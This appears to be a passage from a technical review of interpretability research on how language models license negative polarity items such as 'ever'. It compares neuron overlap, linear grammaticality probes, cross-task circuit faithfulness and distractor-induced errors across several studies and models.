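| Filler-gap dependencies | 7 | 13.18% | 5.16% |
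| NPI licensing | 7 | 6.78% | 3.45% |
| Quantifiers | 4 | 2.14% | 3.02% |

The three kinds of agreement also shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside these models, whereas many other phenomena depend mostly on their own units.

### Does low overlap mean separate mechanisms?

The 6.78% overlap within NPI licensing is nearly seven times what chance would produce and about twice the overlap with other categories, so the low figure doesn't show that NPI licensing is a collection of unrelated abilities. The within-category figures are also hard to compare, because the sets in some categories are much more alike than in others.

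The eight determiner–noun sets are close variants of one test, in which either the noun or the determiner has the wrong number. The seven NPI sets contrast three different things:

| What differs | Number of sets | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licensor | 3 | Only the guests had ever complained | Even the guests had ever complained |
| The NPI | 2 | Even the guests had often complained | Even the guests had ever complained |
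| The licensor's scope | 2 | Only guests who the host likes ever complain | Guests who only the host likes ever complain |

The seven sets form 21 pairs, but the two sets make the same contrast in only five of them. In the other 16, low overlap might just mean that different units respond to a missing licensor and to a misplaced one.

The selection method makes this worse because it ranks units by the value of the t-statistic, not its absolute size, and so favours units that differ in one direction, such as those more active in grammatical sentences. A unit that is active whenever a sentence contains "only" would rank highly in a set where the grammatical sentence has "only" and the ungrammatical one has "even", but not in a scope set, where both sentences have "only". In sets that contrast the NPI, a unit that responds to "ever" would be more active in the ungrammatical sentences and would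 rank near the bottom. Both units could take part in licensing in every set, and the method would still report little overlap.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues' separate searches of attention and MLP block outputs give direct evidence that the NPI sets differ from each other. Most NPI sets relied mainly on attention, but the set that contrasts questions with statements had the largest share of MLP units of all 67 sets, and the set that tests the scope of "only" had the smallest. Comparing only the three sets that change the licensor would be fairer, though it leaves just three pairs. All eight contexts in Kumon and Yanaka's maps change the licensor, so their result is better evidence for differences between licensors than the 6.78% is.

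Filler-gap dependencies are a useful check on the unit-overlap method. Patching and trained directions both revealed a shared mechanism for these dependencies, yet the unit study found only 13.18% overlap among them. The studies used different models, so the results don't directly contradict each other. One likely reason for the low overlap is that the unit study measured activations at the end of the sentence, whereas the filler-gap heads deliver their signal just before the gap. If filler-gap dependencies can share a mechanism and still have low unit overlap, the same may be true of licensing.

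Results from Chinese also make it harder to treat agreement as a special case. In Gemma, polarity items in a Chinese benchmark overlapped by 9.89% with each other and by 1.43% with other categories. Agreement between nouns and classifiers, the counting words Chinese uses with numbers, had a similar within-category overlap of 10.91%.

The agreement figures also have weaknesses. Anaphor agreement has only two sets, one for gender and one for number, so the 23.10% figure comes from a single pair. In another test, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units that respond when one noun or verb replaces another and the sentence stays grammatical. These overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, which is less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement but more than the 6% to 8% between agreement and the rest of syntax. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words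 in general.

Finding a set of units doesn't identify a circuit, because the t-statistic shows which units' activations change when a sentence is ungrammatical, not how the model computes that change or uses it. The residual stream also carries information forward, so one change in an early layer can appear as a separate unit in every later layer. The ablations tested each phenomenon's own units, so they don't show whether agreement depends on the units shared by different types of agreement.

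### A general signal of ungrammaticality

Looking at directions instead of single units gives a very different picture. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, examined 25 models, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences of any kind. Their probe is about as simple as possible. They average the vectors of the grammatical sentences and of the ungrammatical ones, then subtract:

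θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

All the vectors came from the last hidden layer and were centred on their overall mean. The probe classifies a new sentence x as grammatical if θ · x is positive.

Li and Kim measured how far a direction generalises by fitting it to one BLiMP set and testing it on another. They used 40 sets, including all seven for NPIs, giving 1,600 combinations per model. They counted a combination as a success if the probe did significantly better than probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. At the end of the sentence, 55.9% of combinations succeeded on average. The rate rose with model size, from 8% in Pythia 14M to 94% in Llama 3.1 8B.

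Most of this success came from transfer between phenomena. Leaving out the combinations where both sets tested the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points. For example, a probe fitted to agreement errors can often detect quite different errors. However, a probe did not need high accuracy to count as successful. In the five models with the strongest signals, accuracy in English averaged about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

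Li and Kim also tested whether the probes were detecting improbable or odd sentences rather than ungrammatical ones. They fitted some probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should have greatly reduced the accuracy of any probe that relied on probability. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Probes for grammaticality transferred to only 11.2% of tests of properties such as plausibility and truth. The direction therefore seems fairly specific to grammaticality.

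This result and the low unit overlap can both be true of the same model. Suppose a layer has 3,000 units. An agreement error shifts all of them by 0.2 and shifts 30 of them by a further 2. An unlicensed NPI causes the same general shift of 0.2 but shifts a different 30 units by a further 2. If all the units are equally noisy, the top 1% for each error consists of its own 30 units, so the overlap is zero. The two difference vectors still have a cosine similarity of 0.55 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction), so a probe fitted to one error would detect the other better than chance. Selecting the most responsive units emphasises what is specific to each phenomenon, while averaging over all units can reveal a weak signal that they share.

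The shared signal also becomes more general as the sentence goes on. At the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical, probes were on average 14 points more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena. By the final punctuation mark, this advantage had fallen to 6.6 points. We would expect this if a model detected different errors in different ways and then recorded them in a common form. However, part of the advantage exists because sets for the same phenomenon share more words.

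Li and Kim did not intervene on the direction, so it is unknown whether models use it. The direction also can't be the signal that licenses an NPI. Their probes found no general signal at the word before an error, because neither sentence contains an error yet. But licensing has to happen by that word. After "The guests have liked", the model must already make "any" less probable than it would after "No guests have liked".

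## Whether grammatical tasks share a circuit

Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits, whereas the comparisons so far involved single heads, units or directions. They found an NPI circuit in each of their five models, along with circuits for agreement, factual recall and other tasks, and measured how much these circuits overlap. The work appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026.

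### Formal and functional competence

Hanna and colleagues wanted to test a distinction between formal and functional competence that Kyle Mahowald and colleagues proposed in 2024. Formal competence is getting the form of a language right, as in writing "the keys are" instead of "the keys is". Functional competence is using language to achieve something, which can require arithmetic, factual knowledge or an understanding of what other people believe. "The capital of France is Rome" is grammatical but false, so it shows formal but not functional competence.

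The distinction comes from neuroscience. One network in the human brain responds to both grammar and word meaning, but not to mathematics, computer code or reasoning about other minds. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) also cites patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic with nested structure. Some neuroscientists dispute the distinction, partly because much of the evidence comes from brain scans with poor time resolution.

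Language models aren't designed with this division, but training might produce it. The two kinds of ability develop at different speeds. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), OLMo 2 passed 80% accuracy on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens of training, but took at least 300 billion to stay above chance on questions about false beliefs. A model could still use the same components for both, so settling the question requires examining the model's internals.

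If models were organised like the brain, circuits for grammatical tasks would share many components with each other and few with circuits for other tasks. Comparing circuits also bears on whether NPI licensing is a matter of grammar or of inference. A model that licensed "ever" by working out what a sentence entails might use some of the same components for licensing and reasoning.

### Eleven circuits in five models

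Hanna and colleagues chose five formal and five functional tasks. They ran the capital-city task in both directions, which makes eleven circuits per model.

| Task | Example and expected next word | Average circuit size (% of edges) |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal* | | |
| Gendered pronouns | The heroine went home because … she | 0.40 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet … are | 0.71 |
| Wug test (plurals of invented words) | There was one trult. Now there are two … trults | 2.08 |
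| NPI licensing | The customer that the managers liked has … never | 2.24 |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | Roses are a type of … flower | 4.75 |
| *Functional* | | |
| Country to capital | France, whose capital, … Paris | 0.99 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from 1842 to 18 … 43 or later | 1.05 |
| Capital to country | Paris, the capital of … France | 1.78 |
| Coloured objects | I see an orange textbook and a red puzzle. The textbook is … orange | 3.00 |
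| Indirect objects | Alice and Bob went out. Alice gave a bottle to … Bob | 3.24 |
| Entity tracking | The apple is in Box F. Box F contains the … apple | 4.54 |

As before, each circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches 85% faithfulness. All five models scored 98% to 100% on the NPI task.

The circuit sizes are approximate. When Hanna and colleagues raised the threshold to 90%, the NPI circuit grew to 2.44% of edges, as expected, but the Wug circuit shrank from 2.08% to 1.11%. A stricter threshold can't make the smallest adequate circuit smaller if nothing else changes, so some of the size difference between tasks must be noise.

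### Three ways to compare two circuits

Suppose an agreement circuit has 100 edges, a licensing circuit has 300, and 60 edges are in both. The simplest measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

IoU = 60 / (100 + 300 − 60) = 60 / 340 = 0.18

IoU is symmetric, and a difference in size between two circuits limits how high it can be. Even if the 300-edge licensing circuit contained all 100 edges of the agreement circuit, the IoU would only be 100/300, or about 0.33.

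Recall measures how much of one circuit the other contains, so it has a direction:

share of the agreement circuit inside the licensing circuit = 60 / 100 = 0.60

share of the licensing circuit inside the agreement circuit = 60 / 300 = 0.20

Unlike the previous two measures, cross-task faithfulness takes account of what the shared edges do, by running one task's circuit on the other task's sentences. To run the agreement circuit on licensing, researchers do the usual faithfulness test on the customer sentences, but keep the agreement circuit's 100 edges clean instead of the licensing circuit's 300.

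In the earlier example, the preference for "never" over "ever" was 3.0 on the clean input and −2.0 on the corrupted one. If the agreement circuit brings it to −1.0, its faithfulness on licensing is (−1.0 + 2.0) / 5.0 = 0.2. Faithfulness could be much higher if the 60 shared edges include the main route from the first word to "has", or close to zero if they include most of that route but miss one essential link.

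### How much the circuits overlap

Circuits for formal (grammatical) tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with circuits for functional tasks. The median intersection over union (IoU) was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task.

These figures are low but well above chance. Hanna and colleagues built dummy circuits with randomly scored edges and complete paths from input to output, and most had an IoU below 0.02 with the real ones. Even closely related tasks rarely score high, so an IoU of 0.15 is not as small as it sounds. The two capital-city tasks reached 0.43, and three versions of the greater-than task, about years, prices and number sequences, scored 0.25 to 0.31 with each other in Llama 3.

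Differences in circuit size also limit the median IoU between formal tasks. With the average sizes in the table, it could be at most about 0.33, even if every smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one. The corresponding limit for pairs of one formal and one functional task is about 0.46. Relative to these limits, the formal circuits overlap with each other considerably more than the raw medians suggest. But the recall results show that this containment is not specific to grammar, because most other circuits, including functional ones, captured the small pronoun and agreement circuits well. Other circuits captured the larger NPI and hypernymy circuits less well.

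Hanna and colleagues then grouped the tasks by their overlaps with all the others. NPI licensing, agreement and the Wug test formed a purely formal group. This is some evidence that licensing shares machinery with other grammatical tasks, although the next task to join the group was greater-than, which is functional. Hypernymy joined the group of tasks about tracking objects and people. Some researchers would call it functional anyway, since knowing that a rose is a flower is arguably knowledge of the world.

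Two circuits can be grouped together without having many edges in common, because the method compares whole profiles of overlap, and a circuit's size affects its profile. The NPI and Wug circuits are almost the same size at the 85% threshold. However, the three tasks also stayed close together at 90%, when the Wug circuit was less than half the size of the NPI circuit.

The overlap between formal and functional circuits might exist only because the functional tasks use English sentences. Hanna and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 by removing the language from the functional tasks, for example by turning the greater-than task into "1842 < 18". The overlap with formal tasks stayed low but did not disappear. The circuits for plain sums such as "25 + 3 =" and for repeating random tokens had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

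### The connections that every circuit uses

Every MLP block was in all eleven of a model's circuits, and so were some edges. Of these shared edges, 69% ran from one MLP block to another and only 4% had no MLP block at either end, even though attention heads far outnumber MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues call the shared part an "MLP backbone".

They had expected that any shared part might handle low-level processing in the early layers, such as combining pieces of words. Instead, the backbone runs through the whole depth of the model. Its function is unclear, since other researchers have linked MLP blocks to functions ranging from assembling words to storing facts.

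The backbone can't carry a licensing signal from "No" to "has", because that takes attention heads, and only 9% of the shared edges lead into one. The edges shared by all circuits also make up at most 18% of the average NPI circuit, because they can't outnumber the edges in the smallest circuit, which averages 0.40% of the model.

Hanna and colleagues report that removing the shared backbone shrank each circuit by at least half. They must have removed more than the edges common to all circuits, perhaps every connection between MLP blocks, because the common edges make up only 0.40% of the model, far less than half of the larger circuits. Without the backbone, the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the remaining parts of the circuits overlap at nearly the same rate. This does not fit well with their conclusion that the backbone drives most of the overlap.

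### Running one task's circuit on another

Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 for the two directions between formal and functional tasks. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks, including hypernymy, formed one group without any functional tasks.

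A median of 0.11 is still very low. In the customer example, it would move the model's preference from −2.0 to −1.45, leaving "ever" about four times as probable as "never", the correct word on the clean input. So the typical circuit for one grammatical task can't perform another, though it recovers a little of the other task's behaviour, usually more than a functional circuit would.

The pattern was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components, or from neurons (here, single numbers in a component's output), instead of edges. At the component level, the NPI and agreement circuits performed each other's tasks relatively well, and the Wug and pronoun tasks too. At the neuron level, the similarity was more even across the formal tasks. At both levels, the formal tasks again grouped separately from the functional ones.

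These circuits are much larger. The NPI circuit contains 37% of the components or 35% of the neurons, compared with 2.24% of the edges. Keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges, even those the task doesn't need. A borrowed circuit is therefore less likely to be missing an edge that the new task needs, which probably explains some of the improvement. Size alone doesn't explain why the formal tasks group together, though. The indirect-object circuit contains 36% of the components, nearly as many as the NPI circuit, but that task still grouped with the functional ones.

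Kisako and colleagues applied the same circuit-finding method to five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They had no NPI task, but they did test agreement, gendered pronouns and arithmetic. Their main results use the top 2.5% of edges for every task, so the circuits don't differ in size:

| Model | Agreement circuit on pronouns | Pronoun circuit on agreement | Arithmetic circuit on agreement | Agreement circuit on arithmetic |
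|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.48 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.60 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.07 | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.02 |

The two grammatical circuits often transfer much better here than the median of 0.11 suggests. One likely reason is that 2.5% of edges is several times what either task needed in the five-model study, so each circuit has room for edges that help with the other task. The scores also vary widely between models. In Llama, the pronoun circuit almost reproduces agreement, but in Qwen3 4B it contributes almost nothing to it. Hanna and colleagues present their comparisons as averages over models, which can hide differences this large.

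Kisako and colleagues conclude that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate, including those chosen by the 85% threshold. The table supports this more strongly in one direction than the other. The arithmetic circuit is useless for agreement in every model except Llama. But in every model except Gemma, the agreement circuit performs 40% to 52% as well on arithmetic as the arithmetic circuit does.

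### Why the two measures can disagree

Overlap gives every edge the same weight, but a model may depend heavily on a few. In earlier work on GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that overlap and cross-task faithfulness usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.86 when they measured overlap in components. Much of that correlation came from pairs of circuits that have almost nothing in common and so can't perform each other's tasks.

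When two circuits overlap moderately, the amount of overlap is a poor predictor of how well each works on the other's task. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. Two versions of the greater-than task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each circuit worked well on the other version. Size explains part of the difference, since the hypernymy circuit was much larger and so more likely to include the edges other tasks need. The rest depends on whether the shared edges include the few essential ones.

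The measures can also disagree when a model has several ways to do the same task. Suppose two separate groups of heads can each carry enough of the signal from "No" to make "ever" probable. A licensing circuit might contain one group and an agreement circuit the other. The two circuits would overlap little, yet the agreement circuit could still perform the licensing task.

Hanna and colleagues defend cross-task faithfulness by arguing that it reflects how much each edge matters. Weighting the overlap by each edge's estimated effect would reflect this more directly, but the estimates are too inaccurate. In pilot experiments, weighted measures gave nearly the same score for every pair of circuits.

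Like ordinary faithfulness, their preferred measure has the weakness of giving a circuit a higher score for leaving out components that work against the task. The agreement circuit that Kisako and colleagues found in Llama scored 1.60 on its own task, so the pronoun circuit's 0.94 on agreement doesn't mean that it reproduces the model's mechanism almost perfectly. Ranking edges by absolute effect guards against this when a circuit is tested on its own task, but nothing does when it is tested on another. Hanna and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that formal tasks would still share a network if they shared only the components that help.

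A circuit can also score highly because the metric is undemanding. In one of Kisako and colleagues' tasks, the model must identify which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In Llama, the circuits for agreement, pronouns and hypernymy all scored 0.40 or 0.41 on this task, not far below the 0.51 of the task's own circuit. Agreement is unlikely to rely on the order of operations, but the score compares only the first token of each answer, here "2" against "6". When Kisako and colleagues scored complete answers in Qwen3 8B, the three circuits did worse. The NPI metric also compares just two tokens, "never" and "ever", so it could make a circuit from another task look better at licensing than it is.

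Together, the results fit what Hanna and colleagues describe as a loose collection of formal mechanisms. Each grammatical task draws on part of the collection, and some tasks can use more than one combination. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that the evidence favours reusable subroutines over isolated modules, but its main examples are copying names and routing agreement, so it adds little about licensing. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that NPI tests shared few units with other phenomena, which is also compatible with a loose collection.

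### What the NPI circuit covers

The circuit method does not generally fail on licensing. A circuit with about 2% of the edges was enough to reach 85%. The circuit's small size is informative because anyone can reach 85% by adding enough edges. Licensing needed about three times as many edges as agreement, but it is not unusually spread out, since four of the other ten tasks needed larger circuits.

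A circuit of this size is far too large to understand by inspecting its edges. Even in GPT-2 small, 2.24% of the edges would be about 730, and these models are many times larger. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits but didn't work out what individual edges do, so they can't say which heads carry the licensing signal or whether those heads correspond to the ones in Pythia 1B.

The circuit also covers only a small part of licensing. The sentences are adapted from an NPI test in SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests for language models. SyntaxGym's NPI suites come from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, where "no" is the only licensor. A circuit found on these sentences need not include components for NPIs licensed by questions, conditionals or "only".

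It may not include anything for scope either. The original suites include distractors, and a model must satisfy three conditions to pass an item. One is that the NPI must be more probable when a single "no" is on the subject than when it is in the relative clause. Random guessing would pass about 16% of items. Hanna and colleagues only require the model to prefer the correct one of two words, which guessing achieves 50% of the time. Their published pair differs only in whether the sentence starts with "The" or "No", so a model could get it right by checking the first word.

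For the same reason, the grouping with other formal tasks is only weak evidence that licensing depends on grammar rather than inference. Recognising "No" at the start of a sentence requires no reasoning about subsets, and the only formal reasoning task in the comparison was about the order of numbers. A better test would be to find a circuit for judging whether "No student ran" implies "No student ran fast", then run it on NPI sentences with several different licensors.

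## Why models accept unlicensed items

A language model errs when it assigns too high a probability to an NPI in a sentence that doesn't license it. The best-studied errors involve distractors, such as a "no" whose scope doesn't include the NPI.

### The distractor test

The test compares four versions of a sentence. These come from *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*:

| Where "no" appears | Start of the sentence | Is "ever" acceptable next? |
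|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The bill that the senator likes has | No |
| Relative clause (distractor) | The bill that no senator likes has | No |
| Subject (licensor) | No bill that the senator likes has | Yes |
| Both | No bill that no senator likes has | Yes |

Researchers measure the surprisal of "ever", which is −log₂ of its probability, so a one-bit drop in surprisal means the probability has doubled. A "no" on the subject should lower the surprisal of "ever", but a "no" in the relative clause should not change it.

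The two English LSTMs evaluated in 2018 failed this test. Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019) note in *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* that the distractor's effect was at least as large as the licensor's. One network was trained on about nine times as much text as the other, so more data had not solved the problem.

The networks also made scope errors in the other direction, where the item comes before the negation. The Japanese word "shika" ("only") must have a negative verb in its own clause. A Japanese LSTM learned to predict a negative verb after "shika". But when "shika" was in an embedded clause with an affirmative verb, the network wrongly still predicted negation on the main verb.

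People are susceptible to a similar illusion. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* cites a 2008 study by Shravan Vasishth and colleagues, in which an unlicensed NPI disrupted readers less if a distractor came before it. So a small distractor effect is consistent with human reading, but a model differs from human readers if a distractor works as well as a real licensor.

Wilcox and colleagues tested whether explicit training on syntax helps networks license NPIs by training three networks on about 950,000 words of news text. The first was an ordinary LSTM. The second also learned to predict where phrases begin and end. The third, a recurrent neural network grammar, did this too and merged each completed phrase into a single vector. The researchers counted a network as right if it assigned the NPI a higher probability after a licensor than after a distractor. For "ever", the two networks trained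 on syntax were right 88% and 85% of the time, significantly more often than the LSTM. Their scores didn't differ significantly from each other, so merging phrases gave no clear advantage.

None of the networks did significantly better than chance on "any", although it was about six times as common as "ever" in the training text. The free-choice uses of "any", as in "I will eat anything fried", may have made the rule harder to learn. Even the networks trained on syntax assigned both words a higher probability after a distractor than when there was no negative word.

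The same two networks did better with filler-gap dependencies. They predicted a gap inside a relative clause that began with "who", and they didn't carry that prediction over into the main clause. They could therefore confine one dependency to a relative clause, even though "no" inside such a clause still affected their predictions outside it. This suggests that the error with "no" was not simply due to a failure to represent the clause.

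Larger transformers did better. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, most of the models trained for the study did poorly on licensing, whatever their design. GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, did best. The licensing scores combine four NPI tests with six tests of reflexive pronouns such as "herself", so they don't show how much of the improvement was in NPIs.

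### What newer models get wrong

BLiMPPI, published in October 2026, is the broadest recent test of NPIs. It has 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages. Güven and colleagues tested 12 multilingual models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, as well as two sets of small single-language models called Goldfish. They also trained a 5-gram model for each language, which predicts a word from the four before it. The table shows seven of the multilingual models, with each score averaged over the 33 languages:

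| Model | All pairs | Pairs the 5-gram model gets right | Pairs the 5-gram model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.9% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Apertus 70B | 96.8% | 97.9% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.6% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.9% | 93.5% | 87.0% |
| Aya 32B | 89.0% | 91.0% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 87.9% | 92.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.4% | 88.4% | 80.6% |

These are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so today's strongest models probably do better. Of the factors that Güven and colleagues examined, the 5-gram model's answer best predicted where the larger models would go wrong. The 5-gram model errs on pairs in which short word sequences don't help or favor the wrong answer. Within each model family, larger models relied less on these sequences.

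Accuracy also varied between languages. The 12 multilingual models averaged 98.7% on Russian and 98.5% on English, but only 84.3% on Slovak, 83.1% on Norwegian Nynorsk and 77.7% on Icelandic. Icelandic scores ranged from 53.2% for Aya to 93.6% for Gemma 3 27B, though the Icelandic test set has only 47 pairs.

Most pairs in the benchmark (78%) test negative concord items, which are stricter than "ever". In Polish, for example, "nikt" ("nobody") has to appear with a negated verb, so "Nobody came" is "Nikt nie przyszedł", literally "nobody not came". These items were slightly easier for the Goldfish and 5-gram models, as we might expect, since they depend almost entirely on negation. But the multilingual models showed little difference, averaging 92.1% on languages with these items and 91.8% on the others.

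Güven and colleagues also tested whether items that occur in many contexts are harder. For each item, they calculated the entropy of its distribution over licensing contexts:

H = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

Here p(e) is the share of the item's uses in context e. An item that occurs only under negation has an entropy of 0 bits, while one spread evenly over four contexts has 2 bits. Gemma 3 27B was the only multilingual model whose accuracy fell significantly as entropy rose. Güven and colleagues suspect that uneven training data hides the pattern in other models.

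Each multilingual model got only two to four of the 212 English pairs wrong, so there is little left to explain in English. Some of these errors may be due to flawed test items. The native-speaker audit that flagged 30% of the English sample deliberately included pairs on which models strongly preferred the supposedly unacceptable sentence. One group of these pairs used "anyone", which Güven and colleagues removed because of its free-choice use.

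High scores on BLiMPPI also don't show that models aren't misled by distractors. Most of its pairs delete the licensor or replace it with another word, so a model that accepted an NPI after any earlier negative word could do well. BLiMP's two scope sets are a better test, since both sentences in each pair contain the same licensing word.

### A rule that ignores scope

The simplest explanation for the distractor effect is that a model has learned to accept an NPI after any earlier negative word. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* suggests this as one possibility for the LSTMs. Such a rule would rarely cause errors on ordinary text. In *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) collected about 112,000 sentences from books, each containing a negative word that licensed "any" or a related word. In 47% of them, the two words were only two positions apart, which leaves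 little room for a relative clause between them.

A model might also use this rule alongside one that respects scope. Here are some invented amounts that each would add to the logit for "ever":

| Start of the sentence | Rule that respects scope | Rule that accepts any earlier "no" | Both rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill that the senator likes has | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bill that no senator likes has | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
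| No bill that the senator likes has | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| No bill that no senator likes has | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The LSTMs of 2018 resembled the third column, because a distractor helped at least as much as a licensor. For "ever", the networks trained on syntax were closer to the last column. A model that matched the last column would pass Wilcox and colleagues' accuracy test, because the licensor's effect (3.5) is larger than the distractor's (1.5). But the distractor would still make "ever" about 4.5 times as probable relative to other words.

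Patching activations between "No bill that the senator likes has" and "The bill that no senator likes has" could distinguish the two rules. Each sentence contains one "no", so a head that only detects whether "no" has appeared should give the same output at "has" in both, and patching it should change nothing. Patching a head that uses the position of "no" should change the probability of "ever". If patching had no effect for any component at "has", the model would be treating the two sentences alike.

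Comparing the two sentences that begin with "The bill" would instead show which heads respond to the distractor. These may include the negation heads in GPT-2 small.

### Scope information that is outweighed

A model might compute the scope of "no" correctly but give it too little weight. One of the LSTMs that failed the distractor test provides some evidence for this. Jumelet and Hupkes trained a linear classifier on its hidden states to label each word as the licensor, the NPI, or a word before the licensor, inside its scope or after its scope. The classifier labeled 89.7% of words correctly, compared with 72.5% for one that used only summed word vectors.

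The label "after the scope" matters most for distractors, because the unlicensed NPI appears there. The classifier correctly labelled 75% of the words after the scope and wrongly placed 15% inside it. The network's states therefore contained a fair amount of information about where scope ends, even though distractors affected its predictions.

However, this test was easier than the distractor test because, in the published examples, the scope ends at a comma or a conjunction such as "and", which is easier to detect than the end of a relative clause. As with any probe, success doesn't show that the network uses the information.

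#### Reliable and unreliable components in bracket matching

A study of a different task gives better causal evidence that a model can have the right information and still make a mistake. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters could close the brackets in a line of code. The answer was always a single token containing one, two, three or four closing brackets. Every model was always right when the line needed one or two. Most did badly with three or four, and all the GPT-2 models scored 0% with four.

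Rai and colleagues converted the output of each attention head and MLP neuron at the last position into scores for the four possible answers. Most of the accurate components worked for only one of the four bracket counts. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, 38 heads reached 70% accuracy for one count, three for two counts and one for three counts. Many components raised the scores of wrong answers along with the right one. One head in CodeLlama 7B, however, was right almost every time for all four counts, while the whole model averaged 96%.

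They then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four brackets. They strengthened the same heads for every prompt, and accuracy with one and two brackets stayed near 100%, so the change didn't simply favour longer answers.

This shows that the models had useful information that was not reflected in their normal predictions. It is weaker evidence that unreliable components caused the errors, because the main experiments strengthened good heads and did not weaken bad ones. The prompts also came from fixed templates that varied little except for a three-digit number, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the benefit. The gains on arithmetic were mostly smaller. The largest was in Pythia 6.9B, whose multiplication accuracy rose from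 14% to 35%.

Strengthening a head because it matters for the task can also reduce accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, Rai and colleagues added five heads that patching had identified as important at earlier positions, and accuracy fell from about 100% to 4%. A head that carries a licensing signal from "No" to an intermediate word might be an equally poor choice to strengthen.

#### Syntactic features and word cues in garden-path sentences

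Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found useful and irrelevant cues acting together in a task closer to licensing. They studied garden-path sentences, whose beginnings suggest the wrong structure. If "After the politician signed the bill" is followed by a comma, "the bill" is the object of "signed", but if it is followed by "was", "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. Pythia 70M, the smaller of their two models, gave the comma a higher probability than "was".

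Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to find the features behind this preference. For sentences of this type, they found a circuit of 65 features. Some in the later layers detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses. Many in the early layers detected single words. One responded only to "the", which fits either structure, but it still affected which structure the model preferred.

To test the syntactic features, Hanna and Mueller turned the subject detectors on and the object detectors off at "bill", and moved the end-of-clause signal back to "signed". The model then preferred "was". Changing the same number of random features did not have this effect.

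In the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each structure were active at the same time on average, so the model's preference depended on the balance between them. The circuit is incomplete, with a faithfulness of 3.48 where 1 would match the model, so other features must also affect this balance.

#### What this would mean for licensing

These two studies make it plausible that heads responding to any "no" outweigh heads sensitive to scope, but this remains a hypothesis for NPIs because neither study tested them. In the closest experiment, Kumon and Yanaka strengthened three filler-gap heads, but they give no separate result for the scope items.

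The remedy that worked for brackets might not work for distractors. In the toy example, doubling the effect of the rule that respects scope raises the total after a licensor from 3.5 to 5.5 but leaves the total after a distractor at 1.5, because the rule adds nothing there. Strengthening the heads that implement this rule could help if they also made "ever" less probable in unlicensed sentences, but "ever" would still be more probable with a distractor than without any "no".

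Weakening the heads that respond to every "no" would be a more direct test. If they cause the error, the distractor's effect should shrink while a real licensor still makes "ever" more probable. If both effects disappear, the model has no separate scope signal.

How researchers ask for a judgement could also matter. Hanna and Mueller found almost no overlap between the features Gemma 2 2B uses to predict the next word in garden-path sentences and those it uses to answer questions about their meaning. A model may similarly use different components when asked whether a sentence is grammatical than when assigning a probability to "ever".

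### Rare items and contexts

Some wrong judgements may come from a lack of training examples rather than from problems with scope. NPIs are uncommon, and a model may have seen too few examples of a particular item or licensor. BLiMPPI supports this at the level of whole languages. For Aya, Llama and Qwen, accuracy rose significantly with the amount of web text in a language. Gemma and Apertus, whose developers aimed for more balanced multilingual training, showed no such pattern.

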